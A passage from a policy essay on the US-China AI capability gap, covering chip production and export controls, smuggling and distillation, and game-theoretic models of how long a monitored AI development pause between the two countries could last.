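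"Substantially behind" fairly describes Chinese models at hacking, long software projects and the hardest scientific questions, but it exaggerates the gap in ordinary coding and is wrong for school mathematics and everyday questions. The same is true of Trump's "by a lot". Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins told The Korea Times in September that the gap was "narrow and fragile", which describes the gap in time better than the gap in ability. Half a year is very little warning for a government that needs to write a law or negotiate a treaty, but it is quite a long time in an industry where July's third-best model was ninth by September.

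More precise measurements might not change many minds in Washington. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people there how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. None of them had a clear answer.

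## What keeps China close and what holds it back

A lag in months measures only the gap between each country's best models. An AI industry also needs researchers, chip factories, power stations and businesses that use the models, and China has all of these on a scale that only the United States matches. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the two countries far ahead of everyone else. Chinese companies can therefore trail by half a year at the frontier and still be very advanced. Their main shortage is compute, and much of Washington's leverage depends on how long that shortage lasts.

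### What China is good at

Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, according to Chan. That count probably includes many who work in the United States. But Chan also credits laboratories in China with inventions. DeepSeek found a way for a model to refer back to earlier parts of a long text with less computing, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot AI designed a model that can process a million tokens (word fragments) with much less computing and memory than usual.

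Chinese open-weight models have also become standard tools abroad. Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama in popularity, and Airbnb relies heavily on it for customer service. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

Low prices helped these models spread, but the best ones are no longer especially cheap. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for Kimi K3, more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models cost. The Chinese models' popularity hasn't brought in much money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which leaves them much less to spend on chips.

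Beijing's "AI Plus" programme to put AI to use extends to robots, a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. The carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are testing humanoid robots on assembly lines. China already makes the batteries, sensors and motors that robots need, so it can probably build them in large numbers sooner than the United States. Americans still lead in self-driving cars, and Chan counts American companies among the best at the models that control robots.

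China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which partly makes up for its weaker chips. Huawei gets more performance by connecting more chips, but the resulting systems need more power. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent, and uses more electricity for the same work.

Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI chips in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of that market. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

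Beijing now has AI technology of its own to protect, and on 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running restricted models on computers abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public. Open-source exports would get a simpler licence, but Beijing could still use it to stop a company from publishing a model's weights. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

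### How much compute each country has

The usual unit for comparing AI chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The table shows McGuire's estimate alongside independent ones from Epoch AI, including a comparison of company spending from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

| Comparison | China as a share of the US figure |
|---|---|
| AI computing power made in 2026, China and US firms (McGuire) | About 2% |
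| AI computing power made in 2026, Huawei and Nvidia | Under 4% |
| Compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 | About 14% |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre and SpaceX's Colossus 2 | 7% |
| Spending on compute in 2025, MiniMax and Zhipu together and Anthropic | Under 10% |

McGuire's figure of 2 per cent may be a little low. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, with the power of 23 million H100s. If Huawei still accounts for half of Chinese production, China will produce nearly 8 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Its share of the American total would be smaller, since Google, Amazon and others design chips too. The figure is therefore probably between 2 and 8 per cent, and McGuire is right that the shortage is severe.

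Huawei trails Nvidia in both the quality and the number of its chips. Its newest, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100. American export controls stop Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. As a result, SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's manufacturer does.

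High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to a processor, is currently the tighter limit. Epoch estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes this year will use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and that the stockpile will then be gone. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

China owns far more compute than these production figures suggest because it has bought, stockpiled and smuggled foreign chips for years. About 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China. China's share does not include compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

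Chinese companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make this year. DeepSeek intends to use them to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them. Chinese companies can train on domestic chips, though. Meituan, best known for delivering food, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

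### Licensed chips that hardly anyone buys

Under the export controls, an American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell advanced chips to China, and foreign companies need one to resell them. The Trump administration has licensed sales of the H200, but China has ordered few.

A Chinese company that obeyed both governments' rules would have almost nowhere to use Nvidia's H200 chips. American regulators require H200s ordered by Chinese customers to stay in China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Nvidia has told investors that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

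Beijing could change its mind, and the effect would be large. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so by Epoch's figures three million of them would more than double the computing power China had at the end of 2025.

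### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI compute. Allegations in court cases and press investigations add up to nearly 300,000. Epoch scaled that figure up to account for undetected smuggling, then made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much they sold. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000. The full range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI compute.

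In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. Customs records also suggest smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Enforcement of export controls has become a scandal in Washington. According to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026), several agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of smuggling, and Senator Maria Cantwell has asked why the Commerce Department did not act on a classified warning about it in May.

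Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips abroad. No rule capped the amount, and cloud providers did not publish it, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. This makes it hard to tell from Chinese companies' models what Chinese hardware can do. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* describes surprise abroad that Chinese companies could train enormous models on Chinese hardware. But McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

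The Commerce Department released its rule on rented chips as Trump left for Asia on 16 November. The rule requires a licence for rentals above 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit also covers renting through a middleman and can apply to chips already installed. Separately, anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence, unless the recipient is an American company that reports to the government each month, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

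Seven hundred and fifty H100s are enough for serious work, but far fewer than frontier developers use. DeepSeek reported that training V3, a leading model of late 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, an Nvidia chip that calculates about as fast as the H100. At that rate, 750 H100s could repeat the training in about five months. Colossus 2, by comparison, has the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

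The rule has some gaps. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected data centres. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so a social media company might rent chips for that purpose and quietly train a model on them. Officials will judge licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so how strict the rule is will depend on who is in charge. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February to get a licence, and any effect on Chinese models will take longer to appear.

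### How much China owes to American work

American companies show the rest of the industry what works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. They still had to work out the method, but they knew that one existed. Americans also learn from Chinese papers, so published ideas help the country that is ahead too.

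Hiring probably helps the United States more than China. Epoch says that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

The two governments disagree most about distillation. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of copying American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies say Moonshot copied from 18 American models, and that the companies spread their requests over many accounts and intermediaries to avoid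 notice.

The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, saying only that the copying went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China also said, correctly, that distillation is common across the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. But American developers mostly distil their own models, and OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to train competitors. China's reply also doesn't address the fake accounts. Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) warned that the accusation could complicate the coming summit, but the two governments still agreed on their AI dialogue at the summit.

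The companies almost certainly did distil American models, but "the core" is probably an exaggeration. In February Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had made 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build American open models, analysed the figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 exchanges, which he thought would have a negligible effect. Moonshot and MiniMax had collected perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully in the later stages of training, but he still did not consider distillation a crucial factor. He was writing before the September accusations, which involve more companies and a longer campaign.

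The release dates are another reason for doubt. Claude Fable 5, one of the models Moonshot allegedly drew on for Kimi K3, came out in June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot had at most about six weeks to learn from Fable 5, so Fable 5 could have influenced only the end of K3's training.

Laboratory experiments show that distillation can help a lot, but unevenly. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained an open model on worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini. Its score on school word problems rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 3 per cent after training on questions and answers alone. On harder competition problems, its score rose from 1 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent with worked solutions, and to 11 per cent with answers alone. The model was tiny by current standards, and some of the gain on the school problems may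 have come from learning how to set out an answer.

A company also needs its own chips to get the most from what it copies. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and learns from its own attempts. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every test. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both, though the researchers could test this combination only on small models. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate the attempts itself.

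Epoch's best guess is that distillation lets a company match a stronger model's general ability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. The blog post *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) considers even this sort of view overstated, and says Chinese progress would not slow substantially without American models. The effect probably varies by company. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers such as Moonshot distill because they lack good data, while those inside big technology groups can use data from the rest of the business.

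Most of China's progress therefore seems to come from its own researchers, who largely use American chips and often work on problems that Americans have already shown to be solvable. Distillation speeds up the last part of their work. Lambert doubts that anyone can stop distillation completely while American companies sell access to their best models, and he thinks restricting chips would have much more effect.

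### Whether tighter controls could add a year

McGuire thinks that closing the loopholes could stretch the lag from eight months to 18 or 24. He doesn't show how he arrived at those figures, but a rough calculation can test them. Suppose that better methods and more chips together multiply the effective compute behind the best models by ten each year in both countries. The lag then depends on how much less effective compute the follower has:

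lag in months = 12 × log₁₀(leader's effective compute / follower's effective compute)

On this assumption, an eight-month lag means China has about 4.6 times less effective compute than the US. An 18-month lag would require 32 times less, and a 24-month lag 100 times less. To extend the lag from eight months to 18 or 24, Washington would have to multiply China's compute disadvantage by seven or 22. The table shows how much different measures might add to the lag.

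| Change | Months added |
|---|---|
| China loses its smuggled chips, a third of the total | 2 |
| China's compute halves relative to America's | 4 |
| Distillation ends, if it now saves China two-thirds of the compute | 6 |
| China has only the chips it makes, at just under 4% of the American total | 7 |
| China has only the chips it makes, at 1% of the American total | 14 |

McGuire's range is possible only if enforcement is nearly perfect. Confining China to its own chips at just under 4 per cent and ending distillation would give a lag of about 21 months. Reaching that lag would take years, because Chinese companies would keep using the foreign chips they already have. Stopping half of the smuggling and most of the renting would be a success by past standards, and might add a few months. A lag of about one year seems a more realistic aim than two.

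Beijing could also respond by pooling its chips. At the end of 2025, China had the equivalent of about two million H100s, nearly twice as many as Colossus 2 has now, but they are of many types, spread among many owners and mostly in use already. If Beijing badly wanted one frontier model, it could give a single company a large share of them. Tighter controls would then do more to hurt the rest of the country's AI industry than to extend China's lag.

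Chan objects that controls slow China now but may speed up its chip industry later. Chinese leaders decided to build a complete supply chain at home because of the restrictions on Huawei under Trump's first administration and the wider ones of 2022 and 2023. Chinese developers now adapt their models to Huawei's chips, and Huang has called this shift a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. He ran the company that was losing the sales, but Chan has similar concerns and no such stake.

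The controls have made China try harder, but its efforts will not be enough for several years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an advanced lithography machine, though Chan thinks it is probably years from commercial use. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even if China smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could make in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

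Looser export controls also seem unlikely to weaken Beijing's push for self-reliance. Chinese companies could have bought H200 chips this year, but Beijing discouraged them, so it seems committed to that goal whatever Washington does. Tighter controls would therefore add little to China's determination, and would hurt the United States mainly through lost sales and a worse relationship with China.

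### What Washington could bargain with

If tighter controls worked, Washington would have more to offer, because a China 18 months behind and short of chips would value relief much more than it does now. This would help only if the United States were willing to grant some. McGuire argued in July that a longer lead would also let Washington regulate its own companies without worrying that China would catch up.

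If the controls keep leaking, the lag will probably stay between six and nine months and an offer of legal chips will be worth less. The offer would still have some value, because smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price and a supplier can disappear overnight. Beijing's indifference to the H200 suggests that it would ask for something else, most likely memory or the machines for making chips. Those would be much riskier for Washington to sell, because it can stop licensing chips if China breaks an agreement but can't take back a lithography machine or what Chinese engineers have learned from it.

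If China makes enough good chips of its own, it will gain very little from relief from US export controls. Verification would also become harder, because American officials can estimate how many Nvidia chips exist from the records of a few companies but have no such access to Huawei's factories. Going by Epoch's forecast, China is unlikely to make enough good chips before 2030, so Washington has perhaps four years in which it could trade access to chips for limits on AI.

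## Whether a lead makes an agreement easier: a worked model

McGuire would widen the American lead before bargaining, while Plan A would give up some of it for a deal. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model that can test both ideas. He examines how long a pause between a leader and a follower could last if either might cheat, taking Plan A as his example and using its guesses about how far behind the follower is. In his model, a lead gives the leader more time to react if the follower cheats. But if the lead also means the leader would win more of an all-out race, the follower has less reason to keep its word.

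### Why a six-month lag can take a year to close

Gan's follower improves in two ways. Its own research adds a certain amount each month, and it also picks up ideas and methods from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap every month, so it is powerful when there is a lot to copy and fades as the follower draws near. If the leader stops, the number of months the follower needs to draw level is

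T* = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a)

G is the capability gap when the leader stops, a is the capability the follower's own research adds each month, d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the leader in the first section's invented example stops improving. At that point it scores 100 and the follower 88, and both have been gaining two points a month, so the lag is six months. Suppose also that only 0.41 of the follower's two points come from its own research. The other 1.59 come from diffusion, which closes 13.3 per cent of the 12-point gap each month.

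| Months after the leader stops | Gap in points | Follower's speed in points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.4 |

At its original speed the follower would have needed six months. It needs 12 because it loses four-fifths of that speed on the way.

If the follower copied nothing, its catch-up time would equal its lag. So the earlier disagreement between MIRI and Kokotajlo over how much ground China would gain if American AI slowed or stopped is largely about how much China learns from American work. Gan inferred this from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project, rather than measuring it. For those numbers to hold, diffusion would have to supply about 80 per cent of the follower's progress. With an eight-month lag and the same catch-up time, it would have to supply 58 per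 cent.

Diffusion covers published papers and stolen secrets as well as distillation, so 80 per cent may be plausible for China even though its laboratories invent a lot themselves.

Diffusion also matters if the leader slows down without stopping. In the example, a leader moving at half speed would stay ahead, because the gap would settle at about 4.5 points. But the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to under seven, so the leader would have much less time to react if it later stopped completely and the follower did not.

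### Four outcomes and a reason to cheat

Gan then treats the pause as a game between two governments. Each can pause or keep developing stronger models, and he gives each outcome a score. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and complete control of the strategic benefits of AI is worth another 4. The two countries expect to share control equally if they make the same choice. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one keeps developing and 40 per cent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's score, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

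| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the other doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspections, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by advancing whatever the other does. If the other pauses, a government gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the other advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. So both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

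Monitoring makes cheating a gamble. The cheating country gets 3.2 if its secret programme stays hidden, but only 1.0 if inspectors find it in time and the other country resumes development. Once the chance of discovery reaches 32 per cent, cheating is worth no more on average than cooperating, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5, the payoff from cooperation.

Inspectors can therefore miss some cheating, but a discovery only helps if it comes before the follower catches up, while the leader still has time to restart. With a 12-month catch-up time, Gan's inspectors can take 31 months on average to find a secret programme. If the catch-up time were only six months, they would have to inspect twice as intensively for the same 32 per cent chance of finding it in time.

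Each country also has to pay for its share of the monitoring. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5. At the price Gan assumes, enough monitoring costs 0.86 at the start of the pause, so both countries sign.

At the minimum level of monitoring, a follower that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, and a real government might want better odds. If the American government insisted on an even chance of catching it, the cost at the start would be 1.56, slightly more than the whole gain from cooperating. Gan's main example works only if both governments trust incentives to prevent cheating and can tolerate a system that would usually fail to stop any that occurred.

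### Why the pause runs out of time

Chip factories keep running during Gan's pause. Compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. The models and the gap between them stay the same, but a follower that cheats later has more chips and catches up in less time. Inspectors then have to find the secret programme faster, which costs more.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
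|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, but the burden of inspections exceeds the gain from month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but neither country would think them worthwhile.

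How long the pause can last depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last to month 31.8, close to the end of the three-year pause he studies. If it costs twice as much, the pause never starts. The limit falls to month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a warning or compute doubles every three months instead of six.

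An agreement could also require the follower to match the leader's safety research. Gan's follower normally learns half as much about safety as the leader. Matching the leader would make a pause less dangerous, and so worth more to both countries, and would move the limit to month 25.5. Halting new data centres would help too, because only the growth of compute shortens the catch-up time in this model. A pause that stopped that growth would not run out of time in this way. That supports Davidson's proposal to ban new data centres over the version of Plan A in which the factories keep working.

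### A lead that helps and a lead that hurts

The next table shows how the limit changes with the two countries' relative strength. Every row keeps the six-month lag and Gan's original price for monitoring.

| Case | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last month a pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
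| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never starts |
| Leader would get 45% of control in a race | 12.0 | 25.7 |
| Leader would get 55% | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Leader would get 60% | 12.0 | 2.9 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader can close a six-month lag in less than six months, because it has more chips now than the leader had when it made the same progress. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country will pay for that much. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement would become possible, because it would then require a catch-up time of at least 3.45 months. But by Gan's formula, even that agreement would last only about five months.

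A pause can still start when the follower has more chips, if the follower is also further behind. At the original price and with no diffusion, a follower with as much compute as the leader would have to be at least 11.6 months behind. The minimum lag is 7.3 months for a follower with half the leader's compute and 4.9 months for one with a quarter.

China is probably stronger than the follower in Gan's main example, which does its own research at the speed that 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. By the estimates in the previous section, China has about 14 per cent as much AI compute as the United States. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute. If Chinese companies used their chips as well as American ones do, their own research would therefore run at about 37 per cent of the American speed. That would put China between the second and third rows of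 the table, where a pause lasts between two and a half and eight months.

So far, a lead only makes agreement easier. But Gan's main example also assumes that the leader and the follower would each get half the control after an all-out race, and a country with a head start would probably get more. Suppose the leader would get 60 per cent. The follower's payoff from a race falls from 1.0 to 0.76, which ought to make it keener on a deal. But its payoff from a pause falls further, from 2.5 to 2.14, because a pause keeps the leader ahead and so also leaves the follower with the smaller share of control. Successful cheating would still give the follower everything, for a payoff of 3.2.

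The follower therefore gains slightly less by cooperating, 1.38 instead of 1.5, and is much more tempted to cheat. An agreement now needs a catch-up time of more than 11 months and fails after month 2.9. These results quantify the Chinese objection to a freeze.

The terms of the agreement could correct this. Suppose the leader would still get 60 per cent of control in a race but agreed to equal shares in return for a pause. Gan doesn't calculate this case, but under his formulas the limit would be about month 17, which gives more than a year of extra time. The leader would gain 1.26 from the deal instead of 1.62, so it would still prefer the deal to a race.

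### McGuire's plan in the model

McGuire expects a US lead of 18 to 24 months to make Beijing more willing to sign an agreement and more likely to comply with it. The first part of Gan's analysis supports him, since a follower that needs longer to catch up is easier to deter.

How Washington widens the lead matters, though. In Gan's calculations, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, roughly what tighter chip controls might do, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion, through better security at American laboratories, lengthens it to 14.9. A wider gap also gives the follower more to copy. In the example with scores of 100 and 88, even if chip controls stopped the follower's own research, diffusion would hold the lag at about seven and a half months as long as the leader kept advancing at two points a month. If diffusion is anywhere near as strong as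 Gan assumes, McGuire can't get to 18 months with chip controls alone and would also have to stop most of the copying.

The second part of Gan's analysis weakens his case. If a wider lead raised the leader's expected share of control to 60 per cent, catch-up times would have to be about 60 per cent longer to keep the pause the same length. Halving diffusion makes the initial catch-up time only 24 per cent longer. Gan notes that longer catch-up times and a larger share of control would have opposite effects on the pause, but he doesn't connect the size of the lead to the share of control, so his model can't show which effect would be larger.

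The follower also has to deter the leader from cheating by threatening to resume the race, and a very large lead can make that threat empty. By Gan's numbers, a follower that expected less than a third of the control would rather wait than restart a dangerous race it would probably lose. The leader could then cheat without fear, and the follower would have no good reason to sign. This gives a rough threshold for when the earlier worry about who would enforce the American half of McGuire's agreement applies.

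In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a leader shares some of its discoveries with a follower in return for restraint. They find that when being first is very valuable, the leader and follower can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Sharing knowledge works where payments might not, because it keeps the follower strong enough to race again if the leader breaks its promise. This is close to Plan A's reasoning for publishing American methods.

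McGuire's best argument is that superior American models would make Chinese cheating easier to detect. In Gan's terms, this is cheaper monitoring, which has a large effect on how long a pause can last. But American models would only help Washington monitor Beijing, and the agreement also needs Beijing to be able to monitor Washington.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, and he says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The result is very different when he uses the risk figures from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader would rather let a cheat win than restart a race that would probably destroy both countries, so its threat to restart the race is not credible. After six months of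 safety research, a race looks survivable, so the threat becomes credible and the pause works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, cooperation is worth so little that the pause fails almost at once.

The reasons for the changes are more reliable than the dates. Faster catch-up and more expensive monitoring make a pause harder to keep under any payoffs that fit Gan's game. Gan calls the time AI takes to go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists the takeoff period. Its length hardly matters, since doubling it from 18 months to 36 moves the main limit only to month 19.1.

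*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more optimistic about cases of extreme danger. It models two companies whose products become risky once capability gets ahead of safety, and finds that racing stops being a stable outcome when the risk is high enough. The leading company then slows down on its own until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the other company keeps racing. This resembles what Huawei's Eric Xu seemed to want. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but the companies in their model care only about profit. The governments in Gan's model also value control, so each is tempted to cheat even when it understands the risk.

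Gan also assumes that a follower wins as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In his own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does pass the leader, but then slows down because it has nobody to copy. The leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, even if it waits out the full three years. Chinese cheating would be decisive only if Beijing could use a temporary lead to do something important, such as carry out a successful cyberattack on American laboratories. If all that matters is who finishes first, the United States has less to fear from a Chinese breakout than Gan's main example implies.

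Cheating by the leader could then be the greater danger. In Gan's main example, the follower always has 12 months to respond to it. But the leader's chips also multiply during a pause. If a secret American programme could win by making the progress that now takes 12 months at full speed, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

An agreement may be possible without being likely. Even when both countries would be better off pausing, both racing remains a stable outcome in the game, because neither wants to be the only one that stops.

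### When neither side knows the gap

The governments in Gan's model know exactly how far apart they are, but real governments have to guess, and that uncertainty can prevent a deal that would have held. An American government that thought China probably needed 12 months to catch up, but feared that it needed only six, would want monitoring that costs 1.72 at Gan's price. That is more than the 1.5 it would gain from the deal, so it would refuse to sign.

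Without an agreement, better information doesn't always make a race safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two countries racing to build a dangerous technology. Each decides how much effort to put into safety, knowing that safety slows it down. The winner deploys the technology, and an accident would harm both countries.

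If each country knows the other's strength, a narrow gap is very dangerous because both take less care. This example assumes that the country that performs better is certain to win, and that each thinks a rival's victory nearly as bad as a disaster. On the model's scale, where strength ranges from 0 to 1.44, a leader that is 0.09 ahead takes so little care that its technology works safely only 10 per cent of the time. That rises to 50 per cent with a lead of 0.45, and with a lead of 0.9 the leader can be completely safe.

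When the two countries can't see each other's strength, the danger comes mostly from weak countries that cut corners because they assume they are behind. Whether secrecy is safer than openness depends on how likely a small lead is to win the race. In the main simulation, openness is safer when a performance lead of 0.1 gives less than about a 65 per cent chance of winning, and secrecy is safer when the chance is higher.

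Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. It kept building anyway, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. They give the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, as an opposite case, in which a close rival's public demonstration started a race.

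If AI improves gradually, a lag of six or seven months should not decide much, and the US and China would both be safer if they knew how large it really was. If AI is about to start improving itself, the same lag could look like a narrow lead in a decisive race, and confirming it might lead both to take more risks. The model doesn't include agreements, so it can't show how inspections would change these outcomes.

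The effect of a larger gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe find that a moderately hostile follower doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise that work as finding that a larger gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile. McGuire's campaign of maximum pressure would widen the gap and probably increase the hostility.

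### What inspectors would learn

Gan counts the cost of monitoring in resources, such as inspectors and equipment, but these are probably the smaller part of the cost. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the budget for inspections is usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. Kokotajlo's low estimate for monitoring data centres also suggests that inspections would be a small expense.

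Coe and Vaynman argue that what usually prevents agreements is the exposure of secrets. Inspectors who check for banned weapons may also learn where a country is weak or how to attack it. An agreement has to be open enough for each side to detect cheating, but not so open that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than a country can safely allow, no agreement is possible. They calculate that without this problem, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could add inspectors until cheating became pointless.

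Iraq is their starkest case. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s and early 2000s even after he had given up his weapons programmes. The inspectors needed to see his palaces and his security service's offices, and the United States could use what they found there in its efforts to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst when the restricted activity is small, quick, similar to civilian work, or in the same place as other secrets. AI data centres are large and hard to hide, which helps, but the last two conditions apply to them. The same chips train models and serve customers, and the buildings inspectors would visit also contain the model weights, the training methods and the customers' data.

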